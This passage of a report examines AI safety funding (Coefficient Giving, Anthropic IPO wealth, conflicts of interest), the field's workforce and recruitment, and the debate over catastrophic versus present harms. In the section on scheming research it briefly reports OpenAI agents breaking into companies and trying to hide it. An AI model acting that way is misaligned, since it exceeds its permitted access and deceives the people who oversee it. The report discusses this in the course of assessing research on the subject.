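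Coefficient's overall budget is another reason for caution. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects it to give away $2 billion in 2026, and about half of that will go to global health charities. That leaves roughly $1 billion for everything else, including farm animal welfare and scientific research, so AI safety is very unlikely to receive a full billion this year. The plan may include money that Coefficient will pay out later.

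Manifund's figure of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is also an estimate, and is separate from the $250 million that the Foundation pledged to its jobs programme. The Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in "AI resilience" grants, but by November it had not published a list of them. The $200 million figure for Longview comes from a recruitment page that Longview has since taken down.

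Some money appears twice. For example, Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot makes grants of its own. The overlaps probably don't matter much, because the organisations that pass on other funders' money are small.

### Companies and governments

The table leaves out AI companies' spending on their own safety staff, which could be large. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* puts starting pay for technical safety research at some employers at around $1 million a year, including stock. At that rate, 400 researchers would cost almost as much as Coefficient gave to the whole field in 2025. If companies together spent $1 billion a year on safety, Coefficient's expected share of all safety spending in 2026 would be 35% rather than 54%.

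*Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists safety and interpretability research among the activities that Anthropic keeps in the company because they have "both a public benefit component and for-profit value". This partly supports the critics who say that safety research serves products, and it leaves work with no commercial value more dependent on donors and governments.

Companies also support outside research, but the known sums are hard to add up. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025, but NVIDIA sells the chips itself, so the gift may cost it much less. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, has committed $5 million. Leading AI companies created a joint safety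 fund of more than $10 million in 2023, which now appears to be winding down.

The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million that also includes money from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several charities. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer universities awards of about $1.5 million for one year's work on interpretability, control and related subjects.

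### How grants shape an agenda

Gebru argued in a 2022 Wired article, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of AI Safety*, that effective altruists' money was spreading one version of safety through institutes, companies, think tanks and elite universities. She wrote that it reached students early, through grants for campus recruiting and through courses at universities such as Stanford. She expected this to produce more harmful models that companies would present as steps towards "beneficial AGI".

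Donors can often have this kind of influence just by announcing what they want, without telling anyone what to conclude. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for technical research listed the areas it hoped to support. Its call for work on AI governance set out six subjects, after an introduction about AI systems that could soon cause catastrophic harm. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a $10 million call about countries other than the United States and China, has a section on what the foundation won't fund. An excellent researcher who studies biased hiring software might find no suitable call.

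Project Tailwind, which Coefficient Giving launched in September 2026, is an example of how funders screen proposals. It seeks people to found safety organisations, and offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million. *Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, medicine and finance, which have certifiers, regulators and independent auditors, and describes "critical, basic problems that no one owns". But to keep the number of proposals manageable, Coefficient Giving automatically filters out those "not directly related to catastrophic risks from AI". This would exclude a proposal for an independent auditor of hiring software, even though the comparison with finance includes independent auditors.

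The filter is public, so nobody has to waste much time on an application. It also gives people a reason to describe their work differently, because adding the claim about future systems that Harding and Kirk-Giannini complained about can now bring in a lot of money.

Coefficient Giving's work on AI extends beyond Tailwind. Its updates include a $10–30 million funding call for work to make AI improve health and wellbeing, especially for the world's poor. Coefficient runs the call as part of global health rather than AI safety, much as the OpenAI Foundation separates jobs from resilience.

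The Survival and Flourishing Fund is a clearer counterexample. It divided its 2026 round into tracks called Main, Freedom and Fairness, and the Fairness track received about $8 million of the $63 million total, or 13%. It is unclear from the label alone how much of that went to work on racial discrimination or labour. Even if all of it did, it would be less than 0.5% of the safety funding that Manifund expects for 2026. Still, the track shows that a funder whose main concern is human survival can also set aside money for another purpose.

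Money also affects who gets trained. By November 2026, BlueDot had made 95 grants, averaging about $59,000, to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. Coefficient has given about $13 million to 28 organisations that help people enter careers it considers high-impact.

Suppose 100 young researchers want to study catastrophe and another 100 want to study discrimination. If donors fund 60 of the first group and 20 of the second, and the rest take jobs outside research, three-quarters of the remaining researchers will study catastrophe, even though nobody has changed their mind or hidden a result. Social ties between donors and researchers could strengthen this effect.

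Researchers' expectations can matter before they apply for funding. Jason Schukraft, who worked at Open Philanthropy, expected most entries to its contest on AI risk to come from people who shared the staff's basic worldview. He also worried that the judges might miss an excellent point from someone with different conventions of writing and argument. Open Philanthropy considered outside judges but decided against them because it wanted to change its own staff's thinking. Schukraft said he was also working directly with people who disagreed about AI risk. That would help, but only with critics the staff already knew to ask.

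Grantees may also become careful about what they say in public. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation because it found a researcher's public statements contrary to its values. A charity can reasonably refuse to support someone whose conduct it objects to, but other applicants can't easily tell which remarks would lose them a grant.

### Wealth from Anthropic

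Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees at about $370 billion. If they gave away 10% a year, 5% of that $37 billion would match everything Manifund expects AI safety funders to give in 2026, though most of the money will probably go to other causes.

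Two months before the sale, Torres (2026) warned in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that it would bring effective altruism billions of dollars. Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and points to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur now serving 25 years in prison for fraud. Effective altruists had encouraged him to get rich and give the money away. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI.

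In the financial part of the argument, an Anthropic employee gives some of the value of their shares to a safety organisation that tests Anthropic's models or advises governments on how to regulate them. If the organisation publishes something damaging, the shares may fall, and the donor then has less to give. The organisation's staff can notice this without anyone threatening them.

Some people in the field admit the problem. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he wants to stay financially comfortable even if his shares lose their value, but he recognises "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader asked why he took shares at all, since he might have to judge whether further training was safe.

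*Anthropic is not being consistently candid* names Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried as early investors in Anthropic. Yet Tallinn's priorities as a donor include speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches, which could cost Anthropic a great deal. This is some evidence against the view that investors only pay for research that protects their shares.

The conflict could also make safety organisations lenient towards some companies and not others. An evaluator that hoped for donations from Anthropic's staff might be soft on Anthropic but willing to embarrass OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. The Hugging Face report therefore doesn't prove independence from Anthropic. But it isn't evidence against Redwood either, because Redwood's grant came from a fortune Moskovitz made at Facebook.

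Critics sometimes weaken their case by exaggerating who belongs to the effective altruism movement. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, describes Anthropic's newly rich employees as openly effective altruists, secretly so, or at least curious about the movement, which could describe almost anyone. Their financial conflict does not depend on whether they are effective altruists.

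TNW raises a different worry, that money for independent scrutiny will rise and fall with the value of the companies under scrutiny. If that value fell by 80%, Ransohoff's $37 billion a year would shrink to about $7.4 billion. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026), who founded Manifund, thinks a fall of that size within two years is likely enough to plan for. He suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also hold much of their wealth in AI. TNW argues that funding would shrink just as the case for scrutiny grew. That would be true if a dangerous accident caused the crash, but less so if AI had stopped improving.

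### Keeping donors at a distance

In October 2026 Coefficient announced that, by default, it would give any shares it received from investing in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets. The foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) says the aim is to keep Coefficient's work on AI policy "credibly independent". Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

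Under the policy, Coefficient won't profit when a company it has invested in does well. The policy doesn't cover Moskovitz's own early investment in Anthropic, or future donors. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new money. Berger told Semafor, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." That is accurate today, when most of Coefficient's money still comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, but it could become less accurate if Anthropic's founders choose Coefficient to distribute their wealth.

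Astralis has a stricter rule. It takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy, and no single donor dominates it. Manifund's description of the rule doesn't mention people who invest in AI companies, so some conflicts could remain. Astralis still expects to distribute about $100 million in 2026, so a safety funder can refuse company money and remain fairly large.

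Anthropic plans to commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, and says the fund won't use them for lobbying or political donations. The board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. If Anthropic were worth $100 billion at the baseline, the fund would hold $5 billion. If the value rose to $150 billion and the board added 2%, the fund would more than double, to $10.5 billion. Any charity hoping for its money would therefore have a strong interest in Anthropic's growth. Anthropic also owns the fund outright, so the fund isn't an independent donor.

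### Choosing neglected problems

Donors who fund work on catastrophe have reasons unrelated to owning shares. The Chronicle of Philanthropy says Open Philanthropy looks for problems that are important, neglected and possible to make progress on. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that donors can take risks more freely than governments, which answer to voters, or businesses, which answer to shareholders. Berger argues that governments are too slow to build guardrails for AI and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves.

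These are good reasons to fund work on hidden aims in models, which has little commercial value. They can also lead donors away from work on racial harm. According to the Chronicle, most effective altruists don't consider efforts against racism the best use of charitable money. Someone can hold that view and still care a great deal about Black lives. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, puts Coefficient's commitments to global health charities at $4.5 billion over three years, including $2 billion to expand work on malaria, which mostly kills African children. Coefficient's donors therefore do address present suffering, but mostly through medicine and bed nets, which won't help someone rejected by a biased hiring tool.

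A problem also becomes less neglected as donors spend more on it. If Manifund's forecast is right, safety funding will more than triple in a year. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* argues that much of the work needed for a good transition to advanced AI falls outside both safety and biosecurity, and that far fewer people train for it. Donors who prioritise neglected problems should at least check whether the next million dollars would now be better spent on work on biased safety filters than on another project on scheming.

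### Who pays the critics

Critics also depend on funders with their own aims. The Packard Foundation, built on a computer fortune, has given $2.3 million to Humanity AI, a five-year joint effort by philanthropists to "elevate the voice and influence of civil society". The Omidyar Network, created by eBay's founder, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, built on a General Motors fortune, also support research on the social effects of technology. A researcher who concluded that civil society groups had too much influence over AI would be a poor fit for the Packard grant, just as one who thought catastrophe unlikely would be for Tailwind.

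Torres and Shultz both ask readers to subscribe. In the article on Anthropic, Torres reported needing 97 more paying subscribers to cover the year's bills. Subscription income makes Torres independent of foundations, but subscribers who pay to read that effective altruism is a "dangerous cult" may not welcome an article that finds something good in it. This doesn't make the critics wrong, any more than grants from Moskovitz make researchers wrong.

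This report has no source like Manifund's bulletin for critics' funding, and one $2.3 million grant isn't enough to compare totals. If critics have far less money, their views may be less visible than their arguments warrant.

### Whether the money came first

Some of the field's priorities predate the donors' money. Bostrom published his paper on existential risks in 2002, long before Coefficient existed. Berger was sceptical about the organisation's interest in AI when he joined to work on global public health. So donors didn't invent the fear of catastrophe, though they may have made it far more common among researchers.

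A dispute over interpretability research shows how hard this is to settle. In the discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, one reader doubted that the safety movement had sped up the research, because companies have a market incentive to do it anyway. Another replied by comparing how often other researchers cited each company's papers with an outside rating of the company's safety. A link between the two wouldn't show whether the movement had caused the research or whether careful companies tend to do more of it.

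Comparing funded and rejected applicants would give better evidence of whether funding changes what people work on. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a small programme that Manifund hosts, divided $1 million among 33 projects out of 581 applications. Reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects received nothing. Researchers could follow the funded and unfunded applicants for two years. If the unfunded applicants moved to other subjects while the funded ones stayed, the money probably influenced what they worked on. If both groups kept doing the same work, the donors were probably backing people who would have done it anyway. The comparison would have to allow for unfunded applicants who found another safety donor.

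Sudden funding cuts can also help test whether research priorities depend on money. The Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist charity, gave away $5–6 million a year until 2024, but its public database records only $1.2 million for 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its managers blamed the closure partly on institutional friction over certain kinds of grants, rather than a loss of interest in the subject. If many of its former grantees left safety research soon afterwards, while similar people with other funding stayed, that would be good evidence that the priority given to safety depended on money.

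Donors could also run the test in reverse by offering comparable sums for work on racial bias in safety methods. If many researchers who now study catastrophe accept, their current choice of subject probably owes a lot to what donors will fund. The best way to test the charge about Anthropic is to compare how the same evaluators treat Anthropic and its competitors before and after donations from Anthropic's employees arrive. Researchers need to start recording that treatment now, because most of the money hasn't arrived yet.

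## Who does safety research and how they are recruited

Donors can only fund people who apply, and some critics think the field's make-up helps explain which harms it neglects. Testing this requires data on who safety researchers are, and the available data are incomplete.

### The size of the field

An estimate from September 2025 put the field at about 1,100 full-time workers, with roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The same author estimated 400 for 2022. The author used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then guessed from their websites how many staff worked on safety. The results are rough. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, and the policy list includes 25 workers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where an employee thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant.

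More importantly, the estimate counts only people at organisations known for safety work, so it misses most academics who study the same problems. Readers also pointed to missing Chinese institutes. Of the 954 safety papers from ICLR and ICML in 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a known link to a safety organisation or funder. Even if the search missed a few links, most people who write safety papers for these conferences probably work outside the organisations on the list. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people do technical work on existential risk from AI.

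### Gender, race and country

No census of the field exists, but *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports responses from about 125 alignment researchers, most of them under 30. Men made up 84% of the sample and outnumbered women by about nine to one. About 55% were politically progressive, and only four called themselves conservative. Nearly all respondents found the survey through a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with Rationalists, so it probably overrepresents people close to that movement.

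AI research in general is about as male-dominated as safety research. The AI researchers surveyed for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) included 428 men and 52 women, or about eight men for each woman.

Newcomers to safety research are more mixed. MATS is a fellowship that places about 120 people with about 100 mentors in each cohort. Its *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives the gender of applicants and the share who met the mentors' standard.

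| Cohort | Men | Women | Men per woman | Men who passed | Women who passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 377 | 126 | 3.0 | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| 8 | 597 | 228 | 2.6 | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| 9 | 484 | 205 | 2.4 | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 10 (summer 2026) | 918 | 430 | 2.1 | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Across the four cohorts, 8.2% of men and 7.8% of women passed, so selection at MATS doesn't seem to be what keeps women out. Seven of the 70 non-binary applicants passed. These figures leave out more than a third of the applicants to cohort 10, whose gender MATS doesn't report. They also exclude mentors, among whom men outnumbered women 12 to 1 in winter 2023–24.

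Much less is known about race. MATS collects data on it but draws no firm conclusions, because the groups are small and many answers are missing. No other source provides data on race for the field as a whole.

Data on where safety researchers live are not much better, and the closest available figures cover AI researchers in general. Of the 540 respondents who gave a region in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 45% lived in North America, 33% lived in Europe, and only one person lived in Africa. Survey respondents may not be typical, but a full count is unlikely to find safety researchers evenly spread across the world.

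### Getting a place

MATS received 2,210 completed applications for about 120 places in its summer 2026 cohort, or about 18 per place, according to its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*.

A language model first removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. For those who wanted to do experimental research, a model then graded their materials and combined the grades:

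Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution combined machine-learning engineering, software engineering and mathematics. MATS multiplied the research skills grade by 1 if the applicant's experience directly matched the projects on offer, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. An applicant with 9 out of 10 for research in a distant field would therefore get 5.4, less than one with 6 out of 10 in a directly matching field. About 600 applicants passed this stage, and the mentors then ranked those who had applied to them.

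Relevant experience matters in a programme of about ten weeks, so the multiplier is reasonable. But it also favours people who already work on what the mentors study, which makes it harder for outsiders to bring in different questions.

Companies recruit in a similar way. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and they work on questions it considers a high priority. One opinion in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* is that most existing fellowships "act as internship programmes for the labs".

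AI safety fellowships may together produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the size of the whole field as estimated a year earlier. MATS reports that 80% of its fellows from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but less prestigious programmes may do worse. Organisations are short of experienced staff to supervise beginners, so they look for recruits who need little supervision. Knowing somebody is often the most promising way into operations and management jobs, which few fellowships train people for.

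### The field as an epistemic community

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, studied the AI safety field and describe it as an epistemic community, a network of people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. In the Overthink podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says they began in 2022 by looking at who received grants from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. They then examined four channels through which the community spreads its ideas.

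The first is online community-building, which includes career advice as well as forums. 80,000 Hours ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and its job board lists jobs that it says could help prevent an AI catastrophe, including some at OpenAI and Anthropic. A student looking for a job that does good can therefore also pick up the site's ranking of problems. Ahmed found that recruits often had degrees in computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and had read the same few books, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Many moved from campus groups to fellowships and then to AI companies.

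Forecasting influences people less directly. People who argue about whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2040 are already treating its arrival as the event to watch. They could instead forecast how many job applicants biased software will reject next year, but that question is less likely to come up on a forum full of people worried about superintelligence. Ahmed also mentions polling organisations within the community that measure how many people fear AI and pass the results to journalists and policymakers.

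Researchers spread their priorities through their papers, where newcomers look for problems to work on. Researchers also build on each other's forum posts very quickly. The AI Alignment Forum is more selective. Transformer notes that new members need "significant trust" from existing ones, and that a job in alignment isn't enough. An outsider who thinks the forum is asking the wrong questions may find that trust hard to earn.

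Prize competitions offer money for answers to questions the organisers choose. Judges decide what counts as a good answer, as Open Philanthropy's own staff did in its contest on AI risk. Entrants can disagree with the organisers, but only on the chosen subject.

Other fields have textbooks, job boards and prizes too, and cancer researchers learn from each other which problems matter. Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to study AI ethics in the same depth, so they can't show that safety is unusually closed. Starting their study from an effective altruist's grants could also make the field look more unified than it is. Ahmed found most of her interviewees earnest, and not all of them were effective altruists. Some mainly wanted a place to discuss their worries about AI without people laughing at them.

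The most useful warning in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) is about what it calls monoculture, in which a close community relies on trust and reputation and stops noticing its shared mistakes. The paper proposes requiring researchers to share their materials publicly so that outsiders can check their claims. This would help expose faulty experiments, but it would do less to uncover questions that nobody in the community had thought to ask.

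Members can also be wrong about what others in the community believe. Berg and colleagues asked researchers for their own views and to guess their colleagues' views. Most didn't expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. They also overestimated, by about two and a half times, how much their colleagues valued high intelligence compared with qualities such as a strong work ethic. Gebru and Torres accuse the field's founders of ranking people by intelligence, but these results suggest that researchers in 2024 cared about intelligence less than their colleagues assumed. A newcomer who shared that assumption might still decide not to apply.

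### Whether a different workforce would choose different problems

MATS compared the research interests of 719 men and women who applied for its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes. Men's interest exceeded women's most in interpretability, the study of a model's internal mechanisms. Women were more interested than men in cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems and people can work together, and especially in AI governance.

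A field with more women might study less interpretability and more governance, but the difference in research interests between men and women may come from training rather than gender. MATS itself suggested this explanation, since men make up about 80% of people in software engineering and physics, while women make up about 60% in the humanities. If so, recruiting male historians might change the research agenda more than recruiting female physicists would.

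The effect could also be small. Suppose 30% of men and 20% of women want to work on interpretability. In a field with nine men to every woman, 29% of researchers would want to do so. With equal numbers of men and women, the share would fall only to 25%.

The applicants were also choosing among subjects MATS offered, and all had already decided to apply to a safety programme. Governance in this setting can mean trying to stop a rogue AI, so an interest in it is weak evidence of whether someone would rather study biased hiring software. A better test would be to ask people which harms they most want to prevent before showing them any list of projects.

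Berg and colleagues found that women were more likely than men to want alignment to draw on several disciplines, and slightly less likely to think researchers need a technical background. But their sample contained only about a dozen women, so a few different answers could have changed the result. More than 55% of all respondents wanted the field to be more multidisciplinary, so many of the men did too.

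Gender is also a poor explanation for how safety research differs from other AI research, because the proportion of men is similar in both. It could still help explain how safety research differs from ethics research. Checking this would require asking both groups the same questions and comparing people with similar training.

Who holds senior positions may matter more than the overall numbers, because mentors decide which projects to offer and funders decide which mentors to support. If fellows become more varied but mentors stay the same, the agenda could remain unchanged for years. Critics therefore have reason not to dismiss the argument about the field's make-up too early, since any effect would probably appear only when today's fellows start to supervise others.

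### Friends, colleagues and reviewers

Many safety researchers know each other well. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area commonly have close friends, former colleagues and romantic partners at other safety organisations or AI companies. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient, Longview and 80,000 Hours. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded. According to Transformer, Christiano is head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre and is married to a senior adviser on AI at Coefficient.

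These ties have advantages. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research team, told Transformer that he had to vet strangers from scratch but could just message someone he knew. Trust also makes it easier to share early results or sensitive information about a model. If researchers have only a few years to prevent a disaster, saving months on hiring and peer review could be worth a lot.

People outside the safety research circle have less chance to correct its mistakes. In 2023 the AI researcher David Krueger listed reasons that safety researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing at ordinary conferences, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Researchers in language technology have complained that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with the older literature. Dan Hendrycks, who directs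 the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for one kind of interpretability "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

The same worry applies to research on scheming. One group of scientists compared it to attempts to teach apes language 50 years ago, when researchers who wanted to see language tended to find it. They noted that a small, overlapping set of authors from a tight-knit community had written most of the papers claiming that models scheme. OpenAI's agents have since broken into companies and tried to hide it, so the community was right to take the danger seriously. Some of the earlier experiments may still have been weak, and reviewers who didn't already expect models to scheme would have been well placed to find them.

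Close ties are most worrying when an evaluator has to criticise a friend's employer. They don't always prevent criticism, as METR published an embarrassing report on OpenAI. Organisations could reduce the risk by disclosing such relationships and asking someone without them to review the findings. Safety researchers seem aware of the problem, since some in the survey by Berg and colleagues described their community as small, insular and too dependent on a few prominent thinkers.

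### Attempts to widen entry

Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE) started in late 2025 to train and connect Black researchers. About two months later, it had more than 250 people in its online community, over 400 expressions of interest in its fellowship and at least 50 offers to mentor. Black in AI, a separate organisation that Timnit Gebru and Rediet Abebe founded in 2017, covers all of AI research.

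BASE asked for about $351,000 to run its first six months. A year later, its *Creating a Stronger Pipeline into Technical AI Safety Research* reported that BASE had raised about $15,000, of which $10,000 came from Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS and advises BASE. BASE still trained 20 fellows in its first cohort and now runs a part-time course for up to 20 people, with another 20 places planned for February. Funders have far more than $351,000 to spend on AI safety, so a general shortage of money can't explain why BASE raised so little.

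BASE argues that safety teams whose members have similar backgrounds make correlated errors. If each of three reviewers has a 20% chance of missing a danger and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all have the same blind spot, they will miss it together 20% of the time.

The arithmetic is sound, but nobody can tell from a reviewer's race how independent their judgement is. BASE's fellows learn from the same courses as many other safety researchers, so they could have some of the same blind spots. They may still notice failures that others overlook, such as a filter that treats African American English as abuse. BASE wants its researchers to look for the groups and situations that current model tests cover badly.

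BASE also argues that an international treaty on AI would need experts from Africa and Latin America. Demand for training there already far exceeds supply. A three-month fellowship in Cape Town accepted about 1% of applicants and ended up with ten fellows, according to Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. The acceptance rate is much higher at MATS, so a lack of interest can't explain why so few African researchers enter the field. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* puts the cost at about $20,500 per fellow and says the programme helps researchers who face restrictive visa rules elsewhere.

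### Joining the agenda or changing it

People who want a more varied field disagree about what the newcomers should do. Berg and colleagues want to recruit more women, partly because women may see alignment differently, but they still want the recruits to work on alignment. BASE likewise told donors that its fellows might otherwise take jobs making AI more capable. On this view, the field is working on roughly the right problem but includes too few kinds of people.

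Ahmed is more critical of how the community frames the problem. She says it assumes that companies will keep spreading AI everywhere, and so rarely asks where people could do without it. She also thinks it pays too little attention to everyday regulation, such as that of hate speech or copyright. She wants its leading figures to say publicly what society stands to lose if they are wrong. Recruiting more people wouldn't resolve these criticisms if they had to accept the existing priorities to get a place.

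A defender could again appeal to the division of labour, since a researcher who wants to prevent discrimination can join an ethics group instead. This defence works better for a single fellowship than for the whole field, because safety organisations present their work as protecting everyone and advise governments on that basis.

Expecting newcomers to change the agenda is also risky. A Black researcher may be most interested in interpretability, and it would be unfair to treat her as a failure of diversity because she doesn't study race. She should be free to study either. BASE's reading group covers both kinds of work. In early 2026 it held an online session on a paper about power and accountability in AI governance (BASE, 2026), and the next session was on technical safeguards.

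Funding makes that freedom harder to provide. In its first appeal, BASE promised to raise money for ethics separately, so that donations to the appeal could go to "x risk-focused AI safety and EA-aligned work". Its fellowship supported Silva and Oduro's paper on anti-Blackness, but a future fellow who wants to study biased hiring software may need a different donor.

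## Whether catastrophic and present harms compete for attention

By promising to raise money for ethics separately, BASE treated catastrophe and present harms as different causes with different donors. Many critics go further and say that one cause grows at the other's expense. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people assess risk in public debate, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". This is the distraction argument, and it has three premises:

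1. Attention, money and talent for dealing with AI's harms are limited.
2. Concern about catastrophe takes some of them away from present harms.
3. Present harms have the stronger claim on them.

If all three premises are true, people should move some of their effort from catastrophic to present harms. The first premise is hard to deny, although a frightening story about AI could increase the total money and attention going to the whole subject. Most of the disagreement is about the other two.

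Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) discuss the second premise in detail in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They report that critics claim talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. They conclude that these claims are largely unsupported. For example, investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could easily explain both the investment and the fear of extinction.

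Some of their other evidence is weaker. They take Google's withdrawal of an image generator that produced historically inaccurate pictures as a sign that companies still care about immediate harms, but it is at least as good a sign that companies want to avoid embarrassment. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there are some trade-offs. For instance, removing biased and toxic text from training data could reduce present harms but do nothing about the risk of extinction.

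### Public attention

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. A fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would not differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later studies, they also rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how much they would matter.

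The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
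| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would be likely to fall below 0.05 by luck.

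The fall of 0.42 in the second study is the only result that supports the distraction argument, and it narrowly misses the threshold. The third study was larger and found a small rise instead, so the fall was probably due to chance. In all groups, people also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

These results are good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people forget about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi tested what people think after reading a story, but did not test which stories editors leave out. A newspaper that runs a story about extinction may drop one about a biased hiring tool, and its readers then never learn about the tool.

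The experiments also can't show how concern about long-term risks affects funding or legislation. Someone can rate both kinds of harm 10 out of 10, but money spent on one can't be spent on the other. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, so it could still do so in a foundation's budget or a legislature's timetable.

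People who fear extinction may even benefit from talking about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not engaged the public for long, and that people become more concerned when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

### Research money

Grants made around the time extinction first became front-page news give little support to the distraction argument. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the public statements about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

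Funding for work on present harms didn't collapse, but it might have grown faster if nobody had been talking about extinction. Foundations also plan grants months ahead, so any effect could have come later.

Whether the two causes compete for money depends on what each donor would otherwise have funded. If Coefficient Giving cut $100 million from AI safety and bought mosquito nets, researchers who study biased hiring software would gain nothing. But if a government agency with a fixed budget for AI research awards $1.5 million for interpretability, it can't spend that money on studying discrimination.

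Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, complain that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources", citing $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to safety research. The size of that sum doesn't show that it came out of anyone else's budget. A better test would be whether funders that support both kinds of work reduced their grants for work on present harms after they began funding work on catastrophic risks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list funding among the questions their own research leaves open.

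### Safety and ethics researchers as collaborators

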